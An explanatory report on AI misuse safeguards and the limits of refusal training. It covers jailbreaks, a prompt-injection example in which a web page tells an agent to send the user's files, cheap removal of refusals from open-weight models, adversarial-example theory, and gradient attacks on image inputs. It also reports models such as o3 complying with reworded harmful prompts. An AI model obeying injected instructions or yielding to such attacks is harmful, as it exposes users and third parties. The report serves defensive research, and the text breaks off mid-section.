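# Where to put AI safeguards if refusal of harmful inputs cannot be made robust

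## Refusal training and the other places to put a safeguard

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to continue any text a person gives it. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many also work as agents, reading web pages, using software and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Learning from so much human writing also gives them knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures that make such misuse less likely or less damaging.

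The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers have found ways around refusal in one model after another. Researchers disagree about whether better training will fix this weakness or whether it is permanent. The doubt is greatest for models that accept images and sound, which an attacker can adjust far more finely than words. If some attacks will always get past refusal, other safeguards are also needed.

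### How refusal training works

Developers build a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model gets nearly all of its knowledge from a body of text. In post-training, developers shape how it responds to people. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests it judges harmful, is part of post-training.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described the usual methods of refusal training. In supervised fine-tuning, staff collect example requests and the replies they want, including refusals, and the model is trained to imitate those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or another AI system score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model learns a boundary between requests it answers and requests it declines. According to the Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour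 but leaves the underlying capabilities intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusals can still reach what the model learned in pre-training.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, uses a hypothetical example to show what the model has to judge. In it, 1,000 people each ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and a few may mean harm. Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer, because the information is easy to find and useful to know. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home.

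Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same message, and five of them mean harm. Refusing leaves 995 harmless people without an answer, while answering helps the five. Better training cannot change this, because the message doesn't show who means harm. Anthropic accepts this limit. It notes that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves, and it treats each response as a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send that message.

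Attackers also have the advantage of writing the prompt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the company's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which hinted a little more openly at harm. The researchers blame refusal training because it teaches a model to react to the intent a prompt implies, which whoever writes the prompt can choose.

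Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. Each reply in training gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that clearly breaks the content policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but useless reply gets little. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most helpful reply that the policy allows. For the household question, that would be a warning about what to keep apart, without a production method. Yuan and colleagues compared a model given the new training with an otherwise matched model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

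That helps with ambiguous requests, but it is less clear that it helps against attacks, because the same model still reads the attacker's text and decides what is safe to write.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained or configured it to withhold. An input that extracts the step-by-step production method is a jailbreak, but the plain question about household chemicals is not, because Anthropic wants Claude to answer it. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as toxic chemistry. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies may not be comparable.

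In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about cleaning products, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing harmful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards in general, so its figures can include jailbreaks.

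The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack gets the harmful result. A tester who seeks 100 forbidden answers and obtains 20 of them in 2,000 attempts can therefore report 20% or 1%. The rate also depends on whether the tester was an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, or only replayed old attacks. A safeguard can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that it blocks or flags. For example, a parent's question about which cleaning products to store separately is a false positive if it is refused.

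A model might be called "safe" because it refuses most of the harmful requests it receives (average-case reliability) or because no input an attacker could find will make it comply with a harmful request (worst-case robustness). A model can have high average-case reliability and almost no worst-case robustness. GPT-4, released in 2023, is the standard example. Clifford reports in *Preventing AI Misuse* that OpenAI spent six months on its safety and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users jailbroke it within 24 hours of release.

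Models have become harder to break since then. Bengio and colleagues found a slow decline in the success rates that developers report, though attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. A little arithmetic shows how good a model can look while that is true. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

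1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and this reaches one half at ten attempts when *p* is about 6.7%. Such a model withstands 93 attempts in every 100. Even at one success per thousand attempts, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, of course. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which raises the odds, while some requests may never yield to a given method, which lowers them.

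### Three claims about refusal

People who say refusal "does not work" may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The weakest claim is that refusal sometimes fails, which one jailbreak proves and nobody seriously disputes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that technical safeguards in general do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. Little follows from this claim alone, except that developers should keep repairing refusal and should not rely on it by itself.

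A much stronger claim is that nobody can make refusal robust, even in principle. Examples of jailbreaks can't establish this, because the next model might resist them all. It requires a proof, and how widely the proof applies depends on what it assumes about the inputs, the attacker and the defender's computing power. The claim must also be limited to models that still answer harmless requests, a condition its supporters sometimes leave out. Without that condition the claim is false, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly robust.

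The remaining claim, which experiments can help assess, is that developers cannot make refusal robust without the model also refusing an unacceptable number of harmless requests. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, against a pool of attacks that the training process kept updating. At several points during training, they tested the model's resistance to attack and its behaviour on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

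| Training steps | Success of replayed attacks | Success of attacks redesigned for that version | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The model was secure only while it refused everything in the safe set, and it became vulnerable again as it became useful. The gap between the two attack columns also shows that tests that replay old attacks can mislead. At 250 steps, such tests would have made the model look nearly secure. These results come from one small model and one training method. Other hardened forms of refusal training may offer a better tradeoff between security and usefulness, and the results have no bearing on what is possible in principle.

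How many legitimate users it is acceptable to turn away depends on the harm being prevented. Anthropic holds that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one requester in a million could use them to hurt others, and that other tasks are fine even if most requesters mean ill, because they could do so little damage. Turning away 995 people to stop five is not worth it for household chemicals, but it may be for methods of making a pathogen more dangerous. The claim that refusal turns away too many legitimate users could therefore be true of everyday chemistry and false of a narrow area of virology.

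### From the request to its consequence

In the harmful version of the example, someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making a toxic gas at home and intends to use them. Someone else could step in at several points between the request and the injury.

The earliest place to put a safeguard is at the input. The model may refuse a harmful message, or a separate filter may block it before it reaches the model. Both depend on recognising harm in words the attacker chose.

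The next place for a safeguard is the model's knowledge. Capability removal means making a model lack dangerous knowledge or skill, for instance by keeping the relevant details out of its training data, so that it can give little help even if it agrees to. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, a model cannot generate information absent from pre-training unless someone trains it in afterwards or supplies it in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, pointing out that a model may piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material and that much of the knowledge in question is also used in medicine and defence.

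Output monitoring checks what the model produces, during or after generation, and blocks or reports harmful content. It has an advantage over judging the request because an attacker can disguise the question freely but still needs a usable answer, which for this request contains a production method.

A provider can also apply safeguards to accounts, by vetting people before they can use a model or by warning, restricting or banning users whose requests keep triggering the filters. Other safeguards operate in the outside world, where a shop may decline a suspicious purchase or the police may follow up a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classes measures outside the model and its direct deployment environment as societal safeguards. An agent's own actions may cause harm, so its developer can also use containment, which limits the effects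 of the model's output regardless of what anyone has persuaded the model to do. For example, the developer can deny an agent permission to send files so that it cannot leak them.

Where a safeguard sits along this path affects whom it burdens. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that measures near the start, which restrict capabilities, tend to be blunt and hinder legitimate use, while measures nearer the harm are usually better targeted. They prefer the later measures where those are enough. Their case for restricting capabilities is strongest where the harm is severe, the later measures are weak, or the restriction can be narrow.

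GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, groups the same safeguards by the kind of work a developer does. Its *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists five practices: pre-training data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluations. These match the path above as follows, with the Forum's 2025 categories alongside.

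| Where the request could stop | GovAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Post-training; monitoring | Behavioural alignment; detection and intervention |
| Model's knowledge | Pre-training data filtering | Capability limitation |
| Output | Post-training; monitoring | Behavioural alignment; detection and intervention |
| Account | Access control; monitoring | Access control; detection and intervention |
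| Outside world | No separate category | Supporting ecosystem |

Pre-deployment evaluation has no row because it doesn't stop any requests. It helps the developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. Post-training appears twice because a developer can train a model to judge the request, as in refusal training, or the reply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Containment is hard to place because the Forum classes it as access control, a limit on what the model may reach, but it takes effect after every check on the conversation has failed.

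Developers generally use several of these layers together. Anthropic concludes that because other safeguards exist, Claude doesn't need to act as the last line of defence and can answer the 1,000 people.

### Three kinds of attacker

How much each layer is worth depends on who is attacking.

A user with ordinary access sends requests through a chatbot or a developer interface. Every layer of safeguards applies to this user, and the provider can monitor, slow down or ban the account. But the user can try many times, spread a task over several accounts, or go elsewhere. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some companies' defences are hardened while others can be broken quickly and cheaply, so a user refused by one model may get help from another.

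Containment has to provide much of the protection against a third party who plants text or images for an agent to read. The attacker doesn't need an account, so vetting the honest user who holds one doesn't help. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model helps little, because forwarding a private file takes no special expertise. Refusal training is also a poor fit, because the user's request was innocent and the harmful step may look like routine office work.

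Someone who has a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, can run it on a private machine, switch off filters and monitoring by changing a few lines of code, and train the refusals away. Many developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Clifford cites an early study that undid the safety fine-tuning of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough. Of the five places on the path, only the model's knowledge and the outside world still offer any protection, and someone with the weights can try to train missing knowledge back in.

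This attacker can also use strong models. The British government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So for hacking skills, a safeguard that exists only on the provider's servers delays a determined attacker by less than a year.

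## Image classifiers and the theorem that adversarial examples are unavoidable

A proof that refusal cannot be made robust would have to cover every model anyone might build. Researchers first looked for such theorems in a simpler setting, image classification. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ox" or "traffic light". A picture is a continuous input, meaning it is made of finely adjustable numbers, here the brightness of each of three colours at every pixel. An attacker can shift all these numbers slightly at once. Because the size of the shift is measurable, "robust" has an exact meaning: the label stays correct for every picture within a stated distance of the original.

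### The record of image defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network label it wrongly. Neural networks are programs with many adjustable weights, and they had become the best programs at recognising pictures. The researchers found the changes by searching for small alterations that would make a network's error as large as possible. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different pictures, so an attacker did not always need access to the network under attack.

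Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers quickly broke most of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for spotting altered pictures. Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who did not know which one was in use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most attacks rely on the gradient, a calculation of how the network's error responds to each pixel. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, so the adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcame each version of this technique.

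Defences that compress or clean a picture before the model classifies it did no better. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) retested several of them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and their accuracy fell to 0%. The original tests had used weaker attacks. Carlini, Athalye and others had already argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defence needs to be tested by an adaptive attacker.

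One defence, adversarial training, has lasted. Developers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The first version resisted only the simple attack used in training, but later versions trained on stronger attacks remained effective. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, called it the only empirical defence that had lasted.

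### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a classifier still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the leaders as of July 2026. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

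| Test set | Limit on each value | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

These are large improvements on earlier defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new AutoAttack tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which a model from 2020 scored 40.0% and one from 2023 scored 53.6%. Even so, a classifier that an attacker can fool on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures is not robust in the worst-case sense. Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet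 than undefended models of the same or similar design.

The figures in the table could be too high as a guide to what is possible, because AutoAttack attacks every model in the same way and an attack designed for one defence might do better. The three leading models all use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. When Amini and colleagues designed an attack on the method for a small network, the method's benefit shrank to between two and four points. The figures could also be too low, because the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024 and a laboratory with 2026 resources may be able to do better.

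More computing power alone would be an impractical way to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how CIFAR-10 robustness grows with the computing power used in training. With the methods of the time, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. People score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. Measured against people rather than a perfect score, the best classifier's shortfall on CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to 15 points than 25.

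### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best attack raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

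ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, that shift is enough to raise its confidence in a label from 5% to 95%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and each pixel value moves one step up or down at random, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's. The gap widens as pictures get larger because, at a fixed average weight, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to *n*, while the shift from noise grows only with the square root of *n*.

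Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into a one-step attack. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the pictures they altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the attack's success doesn't show that the explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks do not behave like a weighted sum near a given picture, and that they depart from it more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

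It also can't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable, since the size of the shift depends on the weights, and somebody might find better ones. A claim about all classifiers has to be based on the space of possible inputs.

### The sphere theorem

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that holds for every classifier, regardless of its design or training. In the simplest version, the data lie on a sphere in *n* dimensions, where each point is a list of *n* numbers whose squares add up to 1. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path along the surface, so the distance from a pole to the equator is about 1.57.

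The classifier gives every point on the sphere a label. If there are two or more classes, at least one class *c* has a label that covers at most half of the sphere. *V* is the greatest density of *c*'s true members anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. *V* is 1 if the members are spread evenly over the whole sphere and 2 if they are spread evenly over half of it.

Now pick a member of the class at random. The theorem gives a minimum probability that the classifier already mislabels this point or that an adversarial example lies within distance ε of it:

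1 − *V* (π/8)^½ exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2)

The proof takes five steps.

1. Call the region that the classifier labels *c* the inside, and the rest of the sphere the outside. The inside covers at most half of the sphere, so the outside covers at least half.
2. Enlarge the outside by adding every point within ε of it. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, no region that covers at least half of the sphere can end up smaller than a half-sphere enlarged in the same way.
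3. An enlarged half-sphere leaves uncovered at most a fraction (π/8)^½ exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2) of the whole sphere. The enlarged outside therefore leaves no more than that.
4. A member of the class is safe only if it lies inside, since otherwise the classifier mislabels it, and more than ε from the outside, since otherwise an attacker can push it over the border. The safe points are therefore the ones that the enlarged outside leaves uncovered.
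5. The class is nowhere more than *V* times as dense as an even spread. A random member is therefore safe with a probability of at most *V* times the fraction in step 3, and subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

The third step depends on the sphere having many dimensions. The squares of a point's *n* coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√*n*, or 0.03 when *n* is 1,001. Almost every point in the half of the sphere where the first coordinate is positive therefore lies within 0.1 of the half where it is negative. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half of the space.

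With *V* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 62% for *n* = 101 and 99.6% for *n* = 1,001. These figures slightly overstate the effect of an attack. When *V* = 1, the class is spread over the whole sphere but its label covers at most half, so the classifier mislabels at least half of the members without any attack. With *V* = 2, the class can fill exactly the half that carries its label, so a perfect classifier is possible. The bound is then 24% for *n* = 101 but still 99.2% for *n* = 1,001.

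Pictures do not lie on a sphere. Their values run from 0 to 1, so they lie in a cube with *n* dimensions, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected a misprint in it:

1 − *U* exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

*U* is the counterpart of *V*, and ε is now the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3% in any number of dimensions. For a picture with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 is a typical change of about two-thirds of one brightness step per value. The cube bound is much weaker when the rule limits how much any one value can change, as in the leaderboard tests above. At a limit of 8/255, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

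The theorem also applies only to classes whose labels cover at most half of the space, so its implications for a safeguard with two labels, "allow" and "block", depend on which label covers more. If the safeguard allows most possible inputs, the theorem concerns harmful inputs that an attacker can get allowed. If it blocks most of them, the theorem concerns harmless inputs that someone can get blocked. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attackers can get harmful inputs past a safeguard that blocks by default, although such a safeguard must still recognise the harmless inputs that people actually send.

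*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It starts with the set of inputs that a classifier already gets wrong, which might be 1% of all inputs. In a space with concentration of measure, a small enlargement of this set covers half of the space, and another small enlargement covers nearly all of it. An attacker can therefore cause an error on almost any input by changing it slightly. The argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

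The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers perfect classifiers, but only because it counts every change of label as a success for the attacker, even if the altered point truly belongs to the new class. If the true classes divide the sphere into two halves, most points lie near the border between them, and a small move can change their true class. But after a small attack on a picture of an ox, people usually still see an ox. The true classes of pictures must therefore lie further apart than the attacker moves, with empty space between them, and *V* increases with the amount of empty space.

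### How little of the space real pictures fill

The theorem guarantees nothing about a class that is even moderately concentrated in the space. On the sphere with *n* = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the bound reaches zero when *V* is about 237, as it would be for a class that evenly fills 1/237 of the sphere. Real pictures fill a far smaller fraction of their space, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, while a picture with randomly chosen pixels looks like television static.

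Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. They first proved that the data must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all members of at least one class lie in a region of tiny volume. If a classifier resists changes of size ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, then some class has at least 1 − δ of its members in a region with a volume of at most

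*C* exp(−*n*ε)

where *C* is the volume that the classifier gives to that label. The reason is that robust points must lie at least ε inside the border of their region, and in high dimensions very little of a region is that far from its border. Shrinking a ball of radius 1 to radius 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume, less than one part in 10⁴⁵. Since people recognise slightly altered pictures well, Pal and colleagues infer that natural pictures are probably concentrated.

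Concentrated data do not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes occupy separate regions that hardly overlap even after each is expanded by 2ε. One of their examples uses the same sphere as the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point and becomes denser towards it, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. *V* is infinite for the first class, so the bound in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is vacuous. A classifier that cuts the sphere with a flat plane separates the two classes, and in high dimensions an attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds on about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. The theorems are compatible because Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers widely spread data, while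 Pal and colleagues' covers concentrated data. But Pal and colleagues proved only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one may be very hard.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube of all possible images a class of pictures fills. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that a classifier had to match to the program that made them. For each class, they found the smallest box that held every example, aligned with the main directions in which the pictures vary. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the sides of the box averaged about 0.45 of the side of the cube. A box with 3,072 dimensions and every side that length would fill roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. At higher resolutions, the box had more dimensions and its sides were shorter.

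The cube bound implies nothing about classes this small. For attacks of realistic strength, it would apply only if the box's sides averaged more than 99.9% of the cube's side length. The measurement is rough because the researchers had only a few hundred original photographs for many classes, and they flipped, rotated and cropped these to make at least 30,000 variants per class. A box around variants of 300 photographs is probably too small, but no reasonable correction would make the box for pumpkin seeds large enough for the bound to apply.

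So the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real pictures. Nor does the measurement show that they are avoidable, because that would also require the classes to lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real pictures.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the limit directly by searching for the set of mistakes that would grow least when an attacker could move every picture by 8/255. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of about 14%, they found a set that grew to only 29%. The best real classifier of the time, with a similar ordinary error rate, failed on 53% of pictures under attack. Concentration of measure could not account for the difference, so they concluded that better classifiers might be possible.

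Later progress supports Mahloujifar and colleagues. They estimated that the lowest possible error rate under attack was 18% for a classifier with an ordinary error rate of about 6%. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 table has an ordinary error rate of 6.4% and fails on 24.7% of pictures under attack, so the gap between practice and the estimate has fallen from 24 points to about 7. The true limit may be lower than 18%, because they searched only among sets made from a limited number of boxes.

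### Why sharper pictures are easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that resolution makes a large difference to how vulnerable classifiers are, although one might expect it to make little difference if geometry isn't the cause. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of the three collections, four resolutions, four network designs and four defence options (none, adversarial training, compression or noise removal). For every network, they measured how much an attacker had to change the pictures to fool it on 90% of those it normally got right. The table shows their figures for the most robust network at each resolution, converted into brightness steps out of 255.

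| Collection | Typical change needed at 64 × 64 | Typical change needed at 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | about 15-fold |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | about 6-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | over 20-fold |

"Easier" here means needing a smaller change per pixel, which determines whether anyone would notice. The total distance rose, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values.

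At the highest resolution, forcing one particular wrong label took on average two to four times the mean squared change needed to force any wrong label. That increase is modest, which is bad for defenders because an attacker often wants a specific result and may have no use for a random mistake.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real pictures, or the networks themselves. A reason to suspect the networks is that a classifier for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels could be built to be no easier to attack than one for 64 by 64. It could average each block of four by four pixels and pass the result to the lower-resolution classifier. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so the attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as at the lower resolution. The combined classifier would lose whatever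 accuracy the fine detail provides.

Shafahi and colleagues proved something similar for pictures of handwritten digits that they enlarged by repeating pixels. The best robustness per pixel that any classifier could achieve stayed the same, but networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool. Higher resolution therefore need not make a classifier weaker, but it seems to when networks are built and trained in the usual ways. Nobody has shown how to avoid this without giving up detail, so developers of any model that accepts pictures, including language models, have to assume that higher resolution makes attacks easier.

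### Detecting altered pictures instead

A classifier that can't label every altered picture correctly might still detect the alteration and decline to answer. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a "don't know" label is a way around their theorem, because the other labels might then cover only a small part of the space. An attacker could still alter harmless pictures so that the classifier labels them "don't know", but that may be acceptable. Tramèr proved that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification if computing time is unlimited, though many researchers had thought it was easier.

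His proof turns any good detector into a good classifier. Suppose that a detector is robust at distance ε for some picture. It labels the original correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the picture, which may have been altered. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and use that label.

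This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2. The search always finds something, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered picture and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered picture, and so within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be right.

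The conversion has two drawbacks. First, it halves the distance at which robustness holds, so a detector that is robust at 8/255 gives a classifier that is robust at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. Second, the search in step 2 is computationally intractable for a real network, so nobody would run this classifier in practice.

Tramèr uses it instead to judge whether claims about detectors are believable. The conversion needs no extra training data, and he argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data, not computing time. A claim to have built an excellent detector should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to have built an excellent classifier. He checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One reportedly had at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes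 of 20/255, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of 10/255. The best classifier of 2021 reached 59% at that distance. The claim still looks implausible in 2026, when the leading model reaches only 75.3% against smaller changes of 8/255. Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers later broke several of the detectors.

Defences with mathematically proven accuracy match the factor of two almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best such detector reached 37% at 8/255.

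The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, but the detector fails on every unaltered picture for which the classifier was not robust. A detector built from the leading CIFAR-10 classifier would resist changes of up to 16/255 but would reject or mislabel about a quarter of unaltered pictures. So replacing a classifier with a detector can roughly double how much an attacker has to change a picture, but it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty.

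The proof applies only to measures of distance that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of the size of a sticker placed on an object does not satisfy it. The proof also covers only the detection of altered inputs, so it sets no limit on a monitor that checks a model's answers for harmful content. And because it does not account for computing time, a fast detector might still exist where no fast classifier does. Researchers have had to use cryptography to show what a filter with limited computing power cannot do.

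## Pictures and sound as inputs to language models that refuse

A language model that accepts pictures contains an image-recognition network and inherits that network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Attackers also gain more from exploiting this vulnerability in a chatbot than in an image classifier, because they may get any text the chatbot can write, including help that its developer trained it to withhold, rather than just a wrong label.

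### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list, and looks up each token's vector in a table. If the list has 32,000 tokens, the table has 32,000 rows, and a typed prompt can only give the model vectors from those rows.

Multimodal models take pictures or sound as well as text, and most of them convert the non-text input into vectors in two steps. For a picture, a network called an encoder first cuts it into small squares and computes a vector for each. A second, smaller network, the projector, then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens. Researchers call the resulting vectors soft tokens because they can take any value in a continuous range. The language model processes them in one sequence with the vectors of the user's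 text. Sound goes through the same two steps, starting from a recording that may have 16,000 samples per second.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that developers often take encoders from separately trained models, so small changes designed to fool an ordinary image or audio classifier can fool the encoder too. The language model then works from a wrong description of the input.

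### Pixels compared with words

A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 adjustable values. With 256 brightness levels for each, the picture can carry about 2.7 million bits of information. Twenty tokens from a 32,000-word vocabulary carry

20 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 299 bits

or about 9,000 times less. Even if an attacker may move each value by only one brightness step, up or down, the changes alone can carry some 537,000 bits.

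Pictures also differ from text in how an attacker can search for an input that works. This difference remains even for a text prompt of about 181,000 tokens, which carries as many bits as the picture and which many current models accept. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient, which here gives the effect of every pixel value on the probability of a chosen answer. One calculation covers all 338,688 values and takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs of the model. Changing the pixel values slightly in the direction of the gradient makes the answer a little more likely, and the attacker can repeat this until the model gives it.

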